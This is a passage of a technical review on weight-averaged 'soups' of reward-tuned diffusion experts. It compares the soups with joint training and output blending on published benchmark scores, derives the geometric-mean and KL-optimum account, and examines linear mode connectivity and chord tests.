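For images, Chen and colleagues tried two designs of joint training. In the mixed-data design, the model trains on batches of GenEval, PickScore and OCR prompts, and each image counts only towards the reward for its prompt type. In the other design, images for GenEval and OCR prompts also receive a PickScore, and the training reward is the average of the two scores.

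On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the mixed-data model achieved 92% of the GenEval expert's gain and 102% of the OCR expert's gain, but only 18% of the PickScore expert's gain, measured as above. The soup is better on PickScore and much worse on the other two rewards.

Despite that tie on the Pareto criterion, the difference is clear for most users. If each reward is scaled to 0 at the base model and 100 at its expert, and the three are weighted equally, the joint model averages 70.8 and the equal-share soup 45.5. None of Chen and colleagues' thirteen combinations for this model does better than the PickScore expert alone, which averages 55.5. If the other two rewards are weighted equally, that expert overtakes the joint model only when PickScore gets more than about 44% of the total weight.

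Soups add useful choices mainly when the user wants a high PickScore. The joint model beat three of the thirteen combinations on every reward. Three others beat it only on PickScore, by less than 0.04 points, which is negligible next to the PickScore expert's gain of 1.575. Apart from the GenEval expert, every combination that substantially beat the joint model on some reward gives the PickScore expert a share of at least a third. One such soup, with a share of 0.6 for the PickScore expert and 0.2 for each of the other two, scored 0.78 on GenEval, 22.731 on PickScore and 0.781 on OCR. A user who needs a PickScore above 22.5 could choose this soup but not the joint model.

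Changing the data mixture didn't remove the joint model's weakness. Chen and colleagues trained it with ten sampling ratios, including one with four parts PickScore data to one part for each other reward. The resulting models all stayed within a small region of the trade-off, with limited PickScore gains. The researchers think OCR and other easier rewards dominated the training.

The KL penalty may be another reason. Chen and colleagues report using the same hyperparameters for joint training as for the experts, but the experts' β was four times larger for GenEval and OCR than for PickScore. In a joint run, all three rewards change the same adapter, so a strong penalty on two-thirds of the batches could limit the style change that PickScore rewards. The FLUX results fit this explanation, since the PickScore expert had no penalty and the joint models kept only 1% and 7% of the PickScore gain.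 A joint run with a low β on every batch would test this explanation.

The design that mixes both rewards and data gave inconsistent results. On FLUX it produced the better of the two joint models, with higher PickScore and OCR scores than the mixed-data design and the same GenEval score. On Stable Diffusion its scores barely differed from the base model's, and GenEval fell by a point. This difference suggests that the Stable Diffusion run failed to train properly, so it is weak evidence of what joint training can achieve.

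### Soups as a baseline on Stable Diffusion 1.5

*Diffusion Blend* (2025) reports a comparison in which soups did much worse. It proposes running all the experts at each denoising step and averaging their outputs, and uses rewarded soups as a baseline. The experts are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one tuned on ImageReward and the other on VILA, an aesthetic predictor. Training used only 25 prompts about coloured objects, and the test used 1,000 new prompts of the same kind. VILA scores are rescaled to run from −2 to 2.

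The base model scored −0.22 on ImageReward and −0.14 on VILA. The ImageReward expert reached 0.41 on ImageReward, and the VILA expert reached 0.47 on VILA. A soup that averaged the two experts' weights equally scored −0.12 on ImageReward and −0.04 on VILA, which is 16% of each expert's gain over the base model. A joint model trained on both rewards with equal weighting scored 0.34 and 0.14. Joint models also beat the corresponding soups on both rewards at weightings of 0.2/0.8 and 0.8/0.2.

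The experts were compatible, since averaging their outputs instead of their weights gave 0.27 and 0.21, or 78% and 57% of the gains, though it doubled the generation time. A faster variant, which picks one expert at random at each step with a probability equal to its share, scored 0.31 and 0.14 and took about as long per image as the soup. The soup fell further behind as rewards were added. The mean gain from averaging outputs was 3.3 times the soup's with two rewards, 6.4 times with three and 8.2 times with four.

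*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) found the same weakness in soups. Its method also combines the experts' outputs at each step, but gives more weight to an expert whose next step has a smaller variance. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 again as the base model and equal shares for the two rewards, this method scored 0.61 on ImageReward and 0.26 on VILA. The soup of the same experts scored 0.38 and 0.04, and the base model scored 0.22 and −0.15. The soups often failed on unusual requests, such as a pink banana or a purple backpack with a red apple, which the combined outputs rendered correctly. The paper has no joint-training baseline.

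The table below shows how much of an expert's gain remains at different shares of the soup. The pattern suggests a possible cause of the loss. The PickScore column comes from Chen and colleagues' soups of the PickScore and OCR experts, and the other two columns come from *Diffusion Blend*.

| Expert's share λ | λ² | PickScore gain kept, SD 3.5 M | ImageReward gain kept, SD 1.5 | VILA gain kept, SD 1.5 |
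|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 48% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 83% | 68% | 61% |

The PickScore gain is almost proportional to λ, while the other two gains are much closer to proportional to λ². Averaging the LoRA factors instead of their products scales an expert's own update by λ². The soups in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* also have gains roughly proportional to the square of the share. For both rewards, the gain at a share of 0.5 is 37% of the gain at 0.8, compared with 63% if gains were proportional to the share and 39% if they were proportional to its square.

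This doesn't prove that factor averaging caused the low scores in the middle of the interpolation. Experts trained hard on 25 prompts may have moved too far apart for any average to work, which could also produce low scores there. The factor-averaging explanation also requires the experts to be LoRA adapters, which is true of at least some of those in *Diffusion Blend*. Recomputing the soups from the products BᵢAᵢ would settle the question quickly. Until then, these two sets of results are weak evidence against weight interpolation itself.

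The PickScore column is also evidence about which form Chen and colleagues used. Their soups lost strength almost in proportion to λ, so they probably averaged the products, or used adapters whose A matrices had stayed similar enough that the difference didn't matter.

### Why the comparisons with joint training disagree

In 2023 the soup did better than joint training on two aesthetic rewards, while in 2025 joint training did better on most scores. One difference is how far training could move the experts from the base model. Rame and colleagues trained their experts only on the better half of the images the base model generated, which can make such images more common but never uses images from an improved model. Flow-GRPO generates new images with the current model at every step, so improvements build on each other over thousands of steps. Its experts are likely to be further apart, which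 makes their average less reliable.

The 2023 result is still surprising because the selection of images should have favoured joint training. Suppose the two rewards are independent and normally distributed over the generated images. The half of the images that scores higher on one reward then averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean on that reward and zero on the other. If an equal soup gains half of what each expert gains, it improves by 0.40 standard deviations on both rewards. The half with the higher summed reward averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean on both, so a joint model trains on better examples.

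The soup's lead must therefore come from something other than the data. One plausible explanation is that averaging two training runs cancels some of the random error in each, which would also explain why a small share of the cafe expert improved the ava score. This advantage could determine which model scores higher when the models are lightly tuned. It would matter much less when the experts' gains are large, because an equal soup then loses more by weakening each expert's changes than it gains by reducing noise.

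The joint baselines also had different tasks. In Rame and colleagues' experiment, both rewards scored images generated from the same captions, so each image from a joint model had to satisfy both rewards. In Chen and colleagues' mixed-data design, each reward has its own prompts in both training and testing, so a joint model can learn to count for one kind of prompt and spell for another without having to do both in one image. A soup applies the same averaged weights to every prompt, and each expert was trained on only one kind of prompt.

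Because of this difference, the joint model's high GenEval and OCR scores are less informative about how well it serves users who want everything in one image, such as an attractive poster with four correctly placed objects and a legible title. Scoring every model on such prompts would show whether the joint model can combine its abilities. Chen and colleagues' other design partly addresses this by adding PickScore to the GenEval and OCR images, but no image has to satisfy both GenEval and OCR.

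Joint training probably also had a larger budget than the one-shot soups. Chen and colleagues matched its length to the total for their repeated-merging method, which trains the experts again after each average. That total, over all rewards and rounds, is 20,200 steps on Stable Diffusion and 17,450 on FLUX. The experts in the one-shot soups took 10,200 and 5,200 steps in total. The joint models may therefore have had about twice the training on Stable Diffusion and more than three times on FLUX. The extra steps can't explain the joint model's low PickScore, since even a third of 20,200 is more than the 4,500 steps of the PickScore expert. But they may account for part of its lead on GenEval and OCR.

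## Why averaging weights can average preferences

The usual explanation for why weight averaging works combines three approximations. When the experts' weights are close, averaging them nearly averages their noise predictions. Averaged noise predictions steer sampling towards the geometric mean of the experts' image distributions. If each expert has reached the optimum of its own KL-penalised reward, that geometric mean is the optimum for the weighted average of the rewards.

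### From weights to predictions

Let f(x, θ) be a network's output, where x contains the noisy image, the step number and the prompt. For two experts, write θ_λ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂. Rame and colleagues expand each expert's output around these averaged weights:

f(x, θ₁) = f(x, θ_λ) + (1 − λ) ∇f · (θ₁ − θ₂) + …

f(x, θ₂) = f(x, θ_λ) − λ ∇f · (θ₁ − θ₂) + …

Multiplying the upper line by λ and the lower by 1 − λ and adding them cancels the gradient terms:

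λ f(x, θ₁) + (1 − λ) f(x, θ₂) = f(x, θ_λ) + O(‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²)

One run of the averaged model therefore gives nearly the same output as running both experts and averaging their predictions. The leading term of the error is ½λ(1 − λ) dᵀHd, which is largest at λ = 0.5. Here d = θ₁ − θ₂, and H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. For a toy network with one weight and f(w) = w², experts at 1.0 and 1.2 have an average output of 1.22, and the averaged weight gives 1.21. With experts at 1.0 and 1.4, the two values are 1.48 and 1.44, so doubling the distance quadruples the error. How close the experts must be for the approximation to hold depends on the network's curvature between them.

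*Diffusion Soup* (Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument for text-to-image models, but expands around the base model's weights, so every expert has to stay near the base. In Rame and colleagues' version, the experts only have to stay near each other, so a change they all share does no harm, however large.

Averaging the LoRA factors A and B separately, instead of averaging their products BA, adds a second error of the same kind, because BA is a nonlinear function of A and B. This error also shrinks with the square of the distance between the adapters.

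One can test the approximation by comparing a soup with a model that combines the experts' outputs at every step. Biggs and colleagues did this with two copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1, each fine-tuned on a different set of attractive photographs. The base model scored 0.30 on ImageReward, the soup 0.60 and the combined outputs 0.64. On TIFA, which checks an image against its prompt by having a model answer questions about the image, they scored 85.5, 86.7 and 87.3 respectively. The soup scored close to the combined outputs, but the test isn't clean because a trained classifier set the weights for combining the outputs.

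*Diffusion Blend* compared the soup with the experts' combined outputs, using fixed, equal shares. The soup did much worse, either because the experts were too far apart or because the software averaged the LoRA factors.

Averaging can fail even when two models start from the same weights. Biggs and colleagues averaged the public Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a model that began from the same random weights but was trained on a different image collection. Each model drew a recognisable office with a couch, but their average produced noise because full pretraining had moved their weights too far apart. Averaging works better after fine-tuning, which starts from a fully trained model and changes it relatively little.

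### From predictions to distributions

A network that minimises the noise-prediction loss outputs the average noise ε among all the ways of arriving at the noisy image xₜ. If pₜ is the probability density of xₜ, this average is

E[ε | xₜ] = −√(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log pₜ(xₜ)

The gradient ∇ log pₜ points towards more probable noisy images. The diffusion literature calls it the score, but here "gradient" avoids confusion with reward scores. The factor in front depends only on t, so averaging two experts' predictions for the same xₜ averages their gradients:

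λ ∇ log p₁,ₜ + (1 − λ) ∇ log p₂,ₜ = ∇ log( p₁,ₜ^λ · p₂,ₜ^(1−λ) )

The right-hand side is the gradient of a weighted geometric mean. The same holds for flow-matching models, whose ideal velocity is −(xₜ + t ∇ log pₜ(xₜ))/(1 − t). Averaging velocities averages the gradients as long as the shares sum to one.

A geometric mean differs from a mixture, which would pick one expert at random for each image. Suppose 70% of one expert's images are attractive with the wrong number of objects, 25% are attractive with the right number, and 5% are plain with the right number. For the other expert, the figures are 5%, 25% and 70%. In an equal mixture, 25% of images are attractive with the right number. In the geometric mean, the three kinds have probabilities proportional to √(0.70 × 0.05), 0.25 and √(0.05 × 0.70), which normalize to about 30%, 40% and 30%. Images that are reasonably likely under both experts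 become more common than in the mixture, while those that are likely under only one, including exploits of its reward, become rarer.

Biggs and colleagues use this account to explain why their soups outperform models trained on all the data at once, which are trained to fit the mixture. Each of their experts was trained on a separate collection of images, or shard, and none was trained on a reward. In one experiment, they fine-tuned nine copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on about a thousand images each, covering subjects such as animals, food and vehicles. On ImageReward, a single model trained on all nine shards scored 0.34, the best expert 0.42, a soup built by adding experts only when they improved the result 0.44, and a plain average of all nine experts 0.45. In another experiment, with five sets of attractive photographs, the model trained on all the data scored 0.37, the best expert 0.54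 and the soup 0.59.

In the nine-shard experiment, the combined model trained for 10,000 steps, as long as each specialist, so the specialists in the plain average had nine times as much training in total. When Biggs and colleagues lowered the combined model's learning rate and trained it for 80,000 steps, its TIFA score rose from 85.5 to 85.9. The plain average still scored higher, at 86.2, but by less than half the original margin.

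These results show that averaging can work well for diffusion models, but not that the geometric mean is the reason. In the two-expert test, the classifier probably estimated which shard a noisy image came from. Weighting the experts' outputs by such estimates is a way to sample from the mixture of their distributions, not the geometric mean. The combined outputs still scored 0.64 on ImageReward, higher than the soup, while a single model trained on both shards scored 0.40. Training the experts separately may therefore have mattered more than the kind of mean.

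An experiment by Biggs and colleagues bears more directly on the geometric mean. They split a set of Pokémon pictures in half and trained a model on each half. Both models reproduced some of their training pictures, but the model made by averaging their weights didn't. This fits the geometric mean. A picture that one model has memorised is improbable under the other, so the geometric mean would rarely produce it, whereas a mixture would still produce it about half as often as the first model does. However, averaging the weights also halves the strength of each model's changes, which alone could reduce memorisation. Averaging one of the models with the base model would show how much of the effect comes from this weakening.

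In the other experiment, a soup of a Pokémon model and a sketch model drew line-art cartoon characters, although neither training set contained any. Biggs and colleagues hypothesize that the geometric mean explains this blending of styles.

### Where averaged gradients miss the target

Averaging gradients gives the geometric mean exactly only when the images contain no noise. At earlier sampling steps, it gives the geometric mean of the two noisy distributions, but a correct sampler needs the distribution obtained by taking the geometric mean of the clean distributions and then adding noise. Biggs and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that their intermediate distributions differ from those of the noising process.

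A one-dimensional example shows the size of the problem. If one expert generates samples from N(0, 1) and the other from N(0, 4), where the second number is the variance, the product of the square roots of their densities is proportional to exp(−x²/4 − x²/16) = exp(−x²/3.2). Their equally weighted geometric mean therefore has variance 1.6.

With added noise of variance 1, the geometric mean has variance 2.6 and gradient −x/2.6, or about −0.385x. The noisy experts have variances 2 and 5 and gradients −0.5x and −0.2x, which average to −0.35x. The averaged gradient pulls samples towards the centre about 9% too weakly.

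The shortfall never exceeds 10% at any noise level, but it accumulates because each sampling step starts where the previous one ended. A deterministic sampler shrinks the initial noise to a standard deviation of 1 under one expert and 2 under the other. Averaging the gradients averages the rates of shrinkage, so the soup ends with a standard deviation of √(1 × 2), or a variance of 2.0. A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step ends with a variance of (4/3) ln 4, or about 1.85. With the correct gradient, both samplers would reach a variance of 1.6.

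The proof in *Diffusion Soup* avoids this problem by using Langevin dynamics, which alternates small gradient steps with small amounts of noise until the distribution settles. It would reach a variance of 1.6 if run for long enough at almost zero noise. Ordinary samplers take a few dozen steps in total and don't reach a settled distribution.

Flawed gradients also affect some samplers more than others. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) compares the two samplers on the same pretrained model of 25 Gaussian clusters. DDIM, which is deterministic, left samples stranded between clusters more often, while the noise that DDPM adds at each step helped samples escape. The same averaged model might therefore look better or worse depending on the sampler.

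The error in the Gaussian example arises because the experts have different variances. If they generate N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), the geometric mean is N(1, 1), and the averaged gradient is exact at every noise level. Soups should therefore do better when the experts have shifted the same distribution in different directions than when one expert's outputs have lost their variety, as happened with Liu and colleagues' PickScore expert without a KL penalty.

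### From distributions to preferences

Fix a prompt, and let p₀ be the distribution of images that the base model generates for it. Training on a reward r with penalty β looks for the distribution p that maximises

E_p[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The divergence is E_p[log p(x) − log p₀(x)]. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

−β · KL(p ‖ p*) + β log Z, where p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

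Z makes the probabilities of p* sum to one and doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at p = p*. Under p*, if one image's reward is β higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e (about 2.7) times what it was under the base model.

Suppose each expert has reached its own optimum, pᵢ ∝ p₀ · exp(rᵢ/βᵢ). Since the shares sum to one, their weighted geometric mean is

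p₁^λ₁ · … · pₙ^λₙ ∝ p₀ · exp(λ₁r₁/β₁ + … + λₙrₙ/βₙ)

If all the penalties equal β, the exponent is (λ₁r₁ + … + λₙrₙ)/β. The geometric mean is then the distribution that joint training on the λ-weighted reward would reach with the same penalty, so the developer can set λ equal to the user's preference.

When the penalties are unequal, each reward has the weight λᵢ/βᵢ, so an expert with a weak penalty counts for more than its share. Chen and colleagues' Stable Diffusion experts for GenEval, PickScore and OCR have β values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04. Equal shares of these experts give the rewards weights of 8.3, 33.3 and 8.3, which correspond to preferences of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Weighting the three rewards equally would require shares of 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9.

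This correction is incomplete because Flow-GRPO also divides each reward by σᵢ, its standard deviation across the images for the same prompt. The weight on the raw reward is then closer to λᵢ/(βᵢσᵢ). Since σᵢ varies between prompts and changes during training, no fixed λ matches a single preference exactly.

This rule can contradict the one from Rame and colleagues' quadratic analysis. For a user who values one raw point of GenEval and one of PickScore equally, the quadratic rule gave the GenEval expert a share of about 10%, whereas the KL rule gives it 80% if we ignore the division by σᵢ. The quadratic rule assumes that each expert sits at the peak of its reward, and it maximises total reward no matter how far the model moves from the base. The KL rule maximises the reward left after subtracting the penalty. Among Chen and colleagues' soups of these two experts, the PickScore expert alone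 has the highest plain sum of scores, 24.12, so the KL rule is the wrong choice for a user who cares only about that sum.

The formula also helps explain why soups are weaker than the experts they combine. In an equal soup of three experts, each reward has a third of the weight it had in its own expert, as if training had used three times the penalty. If the rewards are jointly normal over the base model's images, the average reward rises in proportion to this weight, and the soup's rewards are exactly the λ-weighted averages of the experts' rewards. PickScore comes close to this pattern in Chen and colleagues' soups.

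Much of the joint model's lead in the mixed-data comparison follows from the same formula. With one reward per prompt, the best joint model is tuned to each reward at full strength, while the equal soup approximates a model tuned to each at a third of that strength, so even a perfect average would usually score lower.

A developer can restore the strength by using coefficients that sum to more than one. For the model θ₀ + Σ cᵢΔᵢ, the formula gives p₀ · exp(Σ cᵢrᵢ/βᵢ), so coefficients of 1 add all the rewards at full strength. Using a single expert with c = 0.5 corresponds to training with double the penalty. But larger coefficients move the weights further from the base model, where the predictions may no longer change linearly. *Diffusion Blend* also lets users set the penalty strength after training, but does so by combining outputs.

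### Experts that miss the optimum

Rame and colleagues trained their image experts without a KL penalty, but the training had a target of a similar form. Training on the base model's images with weights w(x) has the target p₀(x) · w(x), up to normalisation. If w = exp(k · r), this is the KL optimum with β = 1/k. Rame and colleagues instead used weights that rise linearly with the reward and dropped the lower-scoring half of the images. The geometric mean of two such targets is p₀ · w₁^λ · w₂^(1−λ), which is zero for any image in the lower half on either reward. If the rewards were independent, only a quarter of the base model's images would remain. The target thus favours images that do reasonably well on both rewards over images that excel on only one.

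Chen and colleagues trained their FLUX PickScore expert with β = 0, which makes it a harder case. As β approaches zero, p₀ · exp(r/β) concentrates on the highest-scoring images, so even a tiny share of this expert should outweigh every other expert. But in their measurements, a soup with a 0.1 share of the PickScore expert and a 0.9 share of the GenEval expert had a PickScore of 22.17, only 7% of the way from the GenEval expert's 22.06 to the PickScore expert's 23.57. Training of the PickScore expert had stopped after 1,250 steps, far from the theoretical limit.

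Experts trained with a penalty may also stop before reaching their optimum, because Chen and colleagues trained each one for a set number of steps. A partly trained expert might resemble p₀ · exp(k · r) with k below 1/β, and k would then replace 1/β in the formula, but this form isn't guaranteed. At the optimum, the probabilities of two images with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, whereas a partly trained expert may have learned to make only one of them more often.

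Reward training can also weaken the connection between predictions and probabilities. The noise-prediction loss trains a network to be a correct denoiser for its training images, so the geometric-mean argument suits models trained on data shards. A policy gradient instead reinforces any sequence of steps that ends in a high-scoring image, so the resulting predictions need not correspond to the log-probability gradients for the images the expert generates. A KL penalty at each step, if training includes one, limits this discrepancy.

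Classifier-free guidance causes a related problem. Many text-to-image systems run the network with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerate the difference:

guided prediction = ε(no prompt) + γ · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)], with γ > 1

Because this formula is linear, averaging the experts' predictions also averages their guided predictions, though a large γ can magnify the errors. But guided predictions are generally not the gradients of a noised image distribution. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) gives examples in which DDIM and DDPM generate different distributions from the same gradients, and neither matches the sharpened distribution guidance is meant to produce. In one example, the intended distribution is N(−3, 1), but DDPM's output has the wrong mean, and DDIM's is also asymmetrical. Averaging two experts' guided predictions therefore does not necessarily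 give the geometric mean of their image distributions.

Finally, the error from averaging the weights accumulates over the sampling steps, as the error in the Gaussian example does. If each step enlarges an existing error by 5%, thirty steps multiply an early error by 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3, and every later step adds its own error. The error in the finished image still shrinks with the square of the distance between the experts, but it can be many times larger than the error in any single prediction.

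## When the straight line between two experts stays good

Two trained models have linear mode connectivity if performance doesn't drop anywhere on the straight line between their weights. The error from averaging weights grows with the square of the distance between the experts, but this rule doesn't give the distance at which an averaged generator stops working. Developers have to find out by building soups at several values of λ and measuring their performance.

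### Barriers and the chord test

For a loss L, where lower is better, *BUMP* (2026) gives a common definition that goes back to Frankle and colleagues (2020). The barrier between two models is the highest loss on the line between them minus the average of their own losses:

max over λ of L(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)]

The models are linearly connected if the barrier is close to zero. This definition assumes both models have about the same loss. If their losses are 1 and 3, the average is 2, and the formula gives a barrier of at least 1 even when the loss rises steadily from the first model to the second. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) avoids this problem by subtracting λL(θ₁) + (1 − λ)L(θ₂) instead. On a graph of loss against λ, this is the chord, the straight line between the endpoint losses. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) compares the loss with the chord at eleven values of λ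 and counts two models as compatible only if the loss does not exceed the chord at any of them.

Experts trained on different rewards need the chord version, because each usually scores much lower on the other's reward. Since higher rewards are better, the inequality also changes direction. Rame and colleagues require that, for every reward Rₖ and every choice of shares,

Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + … + λₙRₖ(θₙ)

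An equal soup of two experts passes this chord test if it scores at least halfway between them on both rewards.

### How the reward's scale affects the result

Whether a soup passes the chord test can depend on the scale used for the reward. On OCR, Chen and colleagues' GenEval and OCR experts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium score 0.658 and 0.934. Their equal soup scores 0.838, which passes because it is above the midpoint of 0.796. The OCR score is roughly the share of characters rendered correctly, so 1/(1 − score) is roughly the number of characters per error. On that scale, the experts score 2.9 and 15.2, and the soup fails because its score of 6.2 is well below the midpoint of 9.0.

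Both scales rank the models in the same order, so they give the same Pareto front. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant doesn't change the result of the chord test. Only a nonlinear rescaling can change it, whenever the soup's score lies strictly between its parents' scores. A soup that scores below both parents fails the test on every increasing scale, which is the clearest sign of a real barrier.

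The size of a shortfall also depends on the units. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) objects that the usual barrier is an absolute number, which doesn't show how serious the loss is on tasks of different difficulty. For rewards, one remedy is to divide the shortfall by the difference between the two experts' scores. For Chen and colleagues' GenEval and PickScore experts, a shortfall of 0.05 is 3% of the difference in PickScore but 29% of the difference in GenEval.

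### When a soup is the best possible compromise

Rame and colleagues' quadratic analysis shows that, in the simplest case, where each reward falls with the squared distance from its own expert, a soup with the right λ is optimal. No other model weights would score higher on the user's weighted sum of the rewards.

These rewards also pass the chord test comfortably. Let Δ be the drop in an expert's own reward from that expert to the other one. The drop grows with the square of the distance, so halfway between the experts the reward has fallen by only Δ/4. The chord has fallen by Δ/2 at that point, so the soup is above it by Δ/4.

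In the more general case, each reward is more sensitive to some parameters than to others, and a single λ may no longer be enough. Let M be the largest ratio, over all parameters, between the rates at which the two rewards fall. It equals 1 when the rates are the same everywhere. Suppose that Δ is the same for both rewards and that a user gives the second reward a weight of μ and the first 1 − μ. The best soup then falls short of the best possible model by at most

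Δ · μ²(1 − μ)²(M − 1)² / [μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M]

For a user who values both rewards equally, the bound simplifies to (Δ/4) · [(M − 1)/(M + 1)]². It is zero at M = 1, about 3% of Δ at M = 2 and 17% at M = 10, and never exceeds 25%.

A model with two parameters, x and y, shows where the gap comes from. Put the first expert at (0, 0) and the second at (1, 1), and let the rewards be

R₁ = 1 − a·x² − b·y²

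R₂ = 1 − b·(x − 1)² − a·(y − 1)²

With a = b = 0.5, the best equal compromise is the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where both rewards are 0.75. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so that M = 9, the midpoint still gives 0.75 on both, but the point (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.91. The first reward now depends mostly on x and the second mostly on y, so the best model takes x almost entirely from the first expert and y almost entirely from the second. That point is not on the line between the experts, so no λ reaches it. The gap of 0.16 equals the maximum given by the formula.

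The midpoint passes the chord test by the same margin in both cases, 0.75 against 0.5. A soup can therefore pass easily and still be far from the Pareto front.

The bound is hard to use for a real generator. It assumes two rewards, parameters that don't interact, and experts that are exactly at the peaks of their rewards. Because M is a maximum, a single parameter that strongly affects one reward and barely affects the other can make M very large. The bound then approaches μ(1 − μ)Δ, even if almost every other parameter affects the two rewards similarly.

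### The chord test on published scores

Chen and colleagues list the scores of two-expert soups at nine mixed values of λ, so the chord test can be applied to seven pairs of experts. The table gives the results at equal shares. Its last column shows how far the soup scores above or below the chord, as a percentage of the difference between its parents' scores.

| Model | Experts | Reward | Soup | Chord | Margin |
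|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 M | GenEval + PickScore | GenEval | 0.85 | 0.845 | +3% |
| | | PickScore | 22.549 | 22.606 | −4% |
| SD 3.5 M | GenEval + OCR | GenEval | 0.82 | 0.805 | +6% |
| | | OCR | 0.838 | 0.796 | +15% |
| SD 3.5 M | PickScore + OCR | PickScore | 22.534 | 22.580 | −3% |
| | | OCR | 0.861 | 0.825 | +17% |
| FLUX | GenEval + PickScore | GenEval | 0.83 | 0.80 | +15% |
| | | PickScore | 22.825 | 22.812 | +1% |
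| FLUX | GenEval + OCR | GenEval | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0% |
| | | OCR | 0.899 | 0.832 | +24% |
| FLUX | PickScore + OCR | PickScore | 22.828 | 22.782 | +3% |
| | | OCR | 0.916 | 0.847 | +28% |
| HunyuanVideo | Visual + motion | Visual quality | 4.13 | 4.085 | +8% |
| | | Motion quality | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0% |

Twelve of the fourteen scores pass, two of them as ties. Both failures are PickScore on Stable Diffusion.

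On FLUX, the midpoint result for PickScore is too favourable, because PickScore falls below the chord when its expert has a smaller share. With the PickScore expert at 0.2 and the GenEval expert making up the rest, the soup scores 22.297 against a chord of 22.359. PickScore is below the chord at shares of 0.1 to 0.4 with the GenEval expert and 0.1 to 0.3 with the OCR expert. On Stable Diffusion, the range is 0.1 to 0.6 with either partner. At larger shares, PickScore is above the chord on both models with either partner. Equal soups of three experts, in which the PickScore expert has a share of one third, also fall below the chord on PickScore, by 0.061 on Stable Diffusion and 0.037 on FLUX. OCR passes at every mixed point of every pair.

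These shortfalls are small. The largest in the two-expert PickScore series is 0.076, or 5% of the difference between the parents. Chen and colleagues' tables have no error bars, and some of the differences are surely noise. GenEval uses 553 cases, so if each case is one independent image, chance could move a margin by about 0.02. The GenEval expert for Stable Diffusion also has slightly different OCR scores in two tables, 0.654 and 0.658. The PickScore pattern is harder to attribute to chance because it recurs in four series, although these share experts and probably prompts.

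None of the 63 two-expert soups scores below both of its parents on either reward, so by the criterion that doesn't depend on scale, these experts have no barrier between them.

A soup that fails the chord test on one reward can still be a good choice. With shares of 0.7 for the GenEval expert and 0.3 for the PickScore expert, the Stable Diffusion soup scores 0.072 below the chord on PickScore but above it on GenEval, with 0.90 against 0.879. On a plot of one reward against the other, the straight line between the two experts has a PickScore of 22.118 at a GenEval score of 0.90, while the soup has 22.232. A user who wants that GenEval score therefore gets a higher PickScore from the soup than the line would suggest, and has no reason to care which λ produced it. Rame and colleagues' evidence for their ava and cafe soups is of this weaker kind, since it shows that the soups' scores lie above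 the line on such a plot.

The quadratic analysis predicts a margin of +25% at the midpoint for every pair, which fits some real rewards better than others. OCR on FLUX comes close, with 24% and 28%, but PickScore stays within 4% of the chord. One likely reason is that the analysis places each expert at the peak of its reward, where small changes to the weights barely lower the reward. The OCR expert for FLUX is near its peak, scoring 0.971 out of a possible 1. The PickScore expert for FLUX scores 23.566, while a later model by Chen and colleagues reached 23.902, so it was still some way below its peak, where even a small step back lowers the reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because the GenEval experts are also near their maximum and their margins are only 0% to 15%.

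The equal soup in *Diffusion Blend* probably fails by much more. It would pass only if the VILA expert scored −0.65 or lower on ImageReward and the ImageReward expert scored −0.55 or lower on VILA, both far below the base model's scores. If factor averaging caused the soup's low scores, the experts could still be linearly connected in full weights.

### Why the experts need the same starting weights

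Rame and colleagues treat a shared pretrained start as the main condition for linear mode connectivity. One reason is that the neurons in a hidden layer can be reordered, together with their connections, without changing the network's output. Two networks that start from different random weights may learn similar features in different positions, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated neurons. *BUMP* describes work by Ainsworth and colleagues (2023), who reordered one network's neurons to match the other's and found no barrier between the aligned pair. Copies of one pretrained model don't need this step, because their neurons correspond from the start.

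Averaging also shrinks weights that have nothing in common. If two independent weights have mean zero and variance v, their average has variance v/2. Experts from the same base model share most of each weight's value, and averaging leaves that shared part unchanged.

Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, studied what it takes to connect diffusion models that do not share a starting point. They trained two small models on photographs of flowers, using different random seeds, and looked for a continuous path of low training loss from one to the other. Their method moves some layers a small step towards the second model, rescales the weights to restore their variance, and retrains until the loss is below 0.03 or 500 rounds have passed. It starts with the outermost layers and gradually adds the inner ones. The path took 16,400 such moves and 59 hours on one graphics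 card.

The training loss stayed below 0.04 along this curved path. An older method, AutoNEB, starts with the straight line and bends it by training intermediate points. Its path still reached a loss of 0.17. Yao and colleagues don't give the loss on the straight line itself, but the AutoNEB result suggests it is high.

Yao and colleagues write that moving all layers at once failed. The problem was milder in their diffusion model measurements, where the average training loss was 0.031 when all layers moved at once and 0.025 with the gradual method. They didn't complete the path in every comparison, so these averages may cover only part of it.

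Low loss also didn't guarantee good images. Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 images from each of 41 models along the path. The models in the middle generally had a worse FID than the two endpoints, although their training loss was about the same. Developers interpolating between image generators should therefore score the images as well as check the loss.

Training loss can rise slightly even along a short straight line between two models. Near the end of the path, Yao and colleagues drew a straight line to the target from a model whose layers already pointed in almost the same direction as the target's. The loss peaked at 0.038 on this line, compared with a maximum of 0.034 on the path before it.

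### How far training can move them

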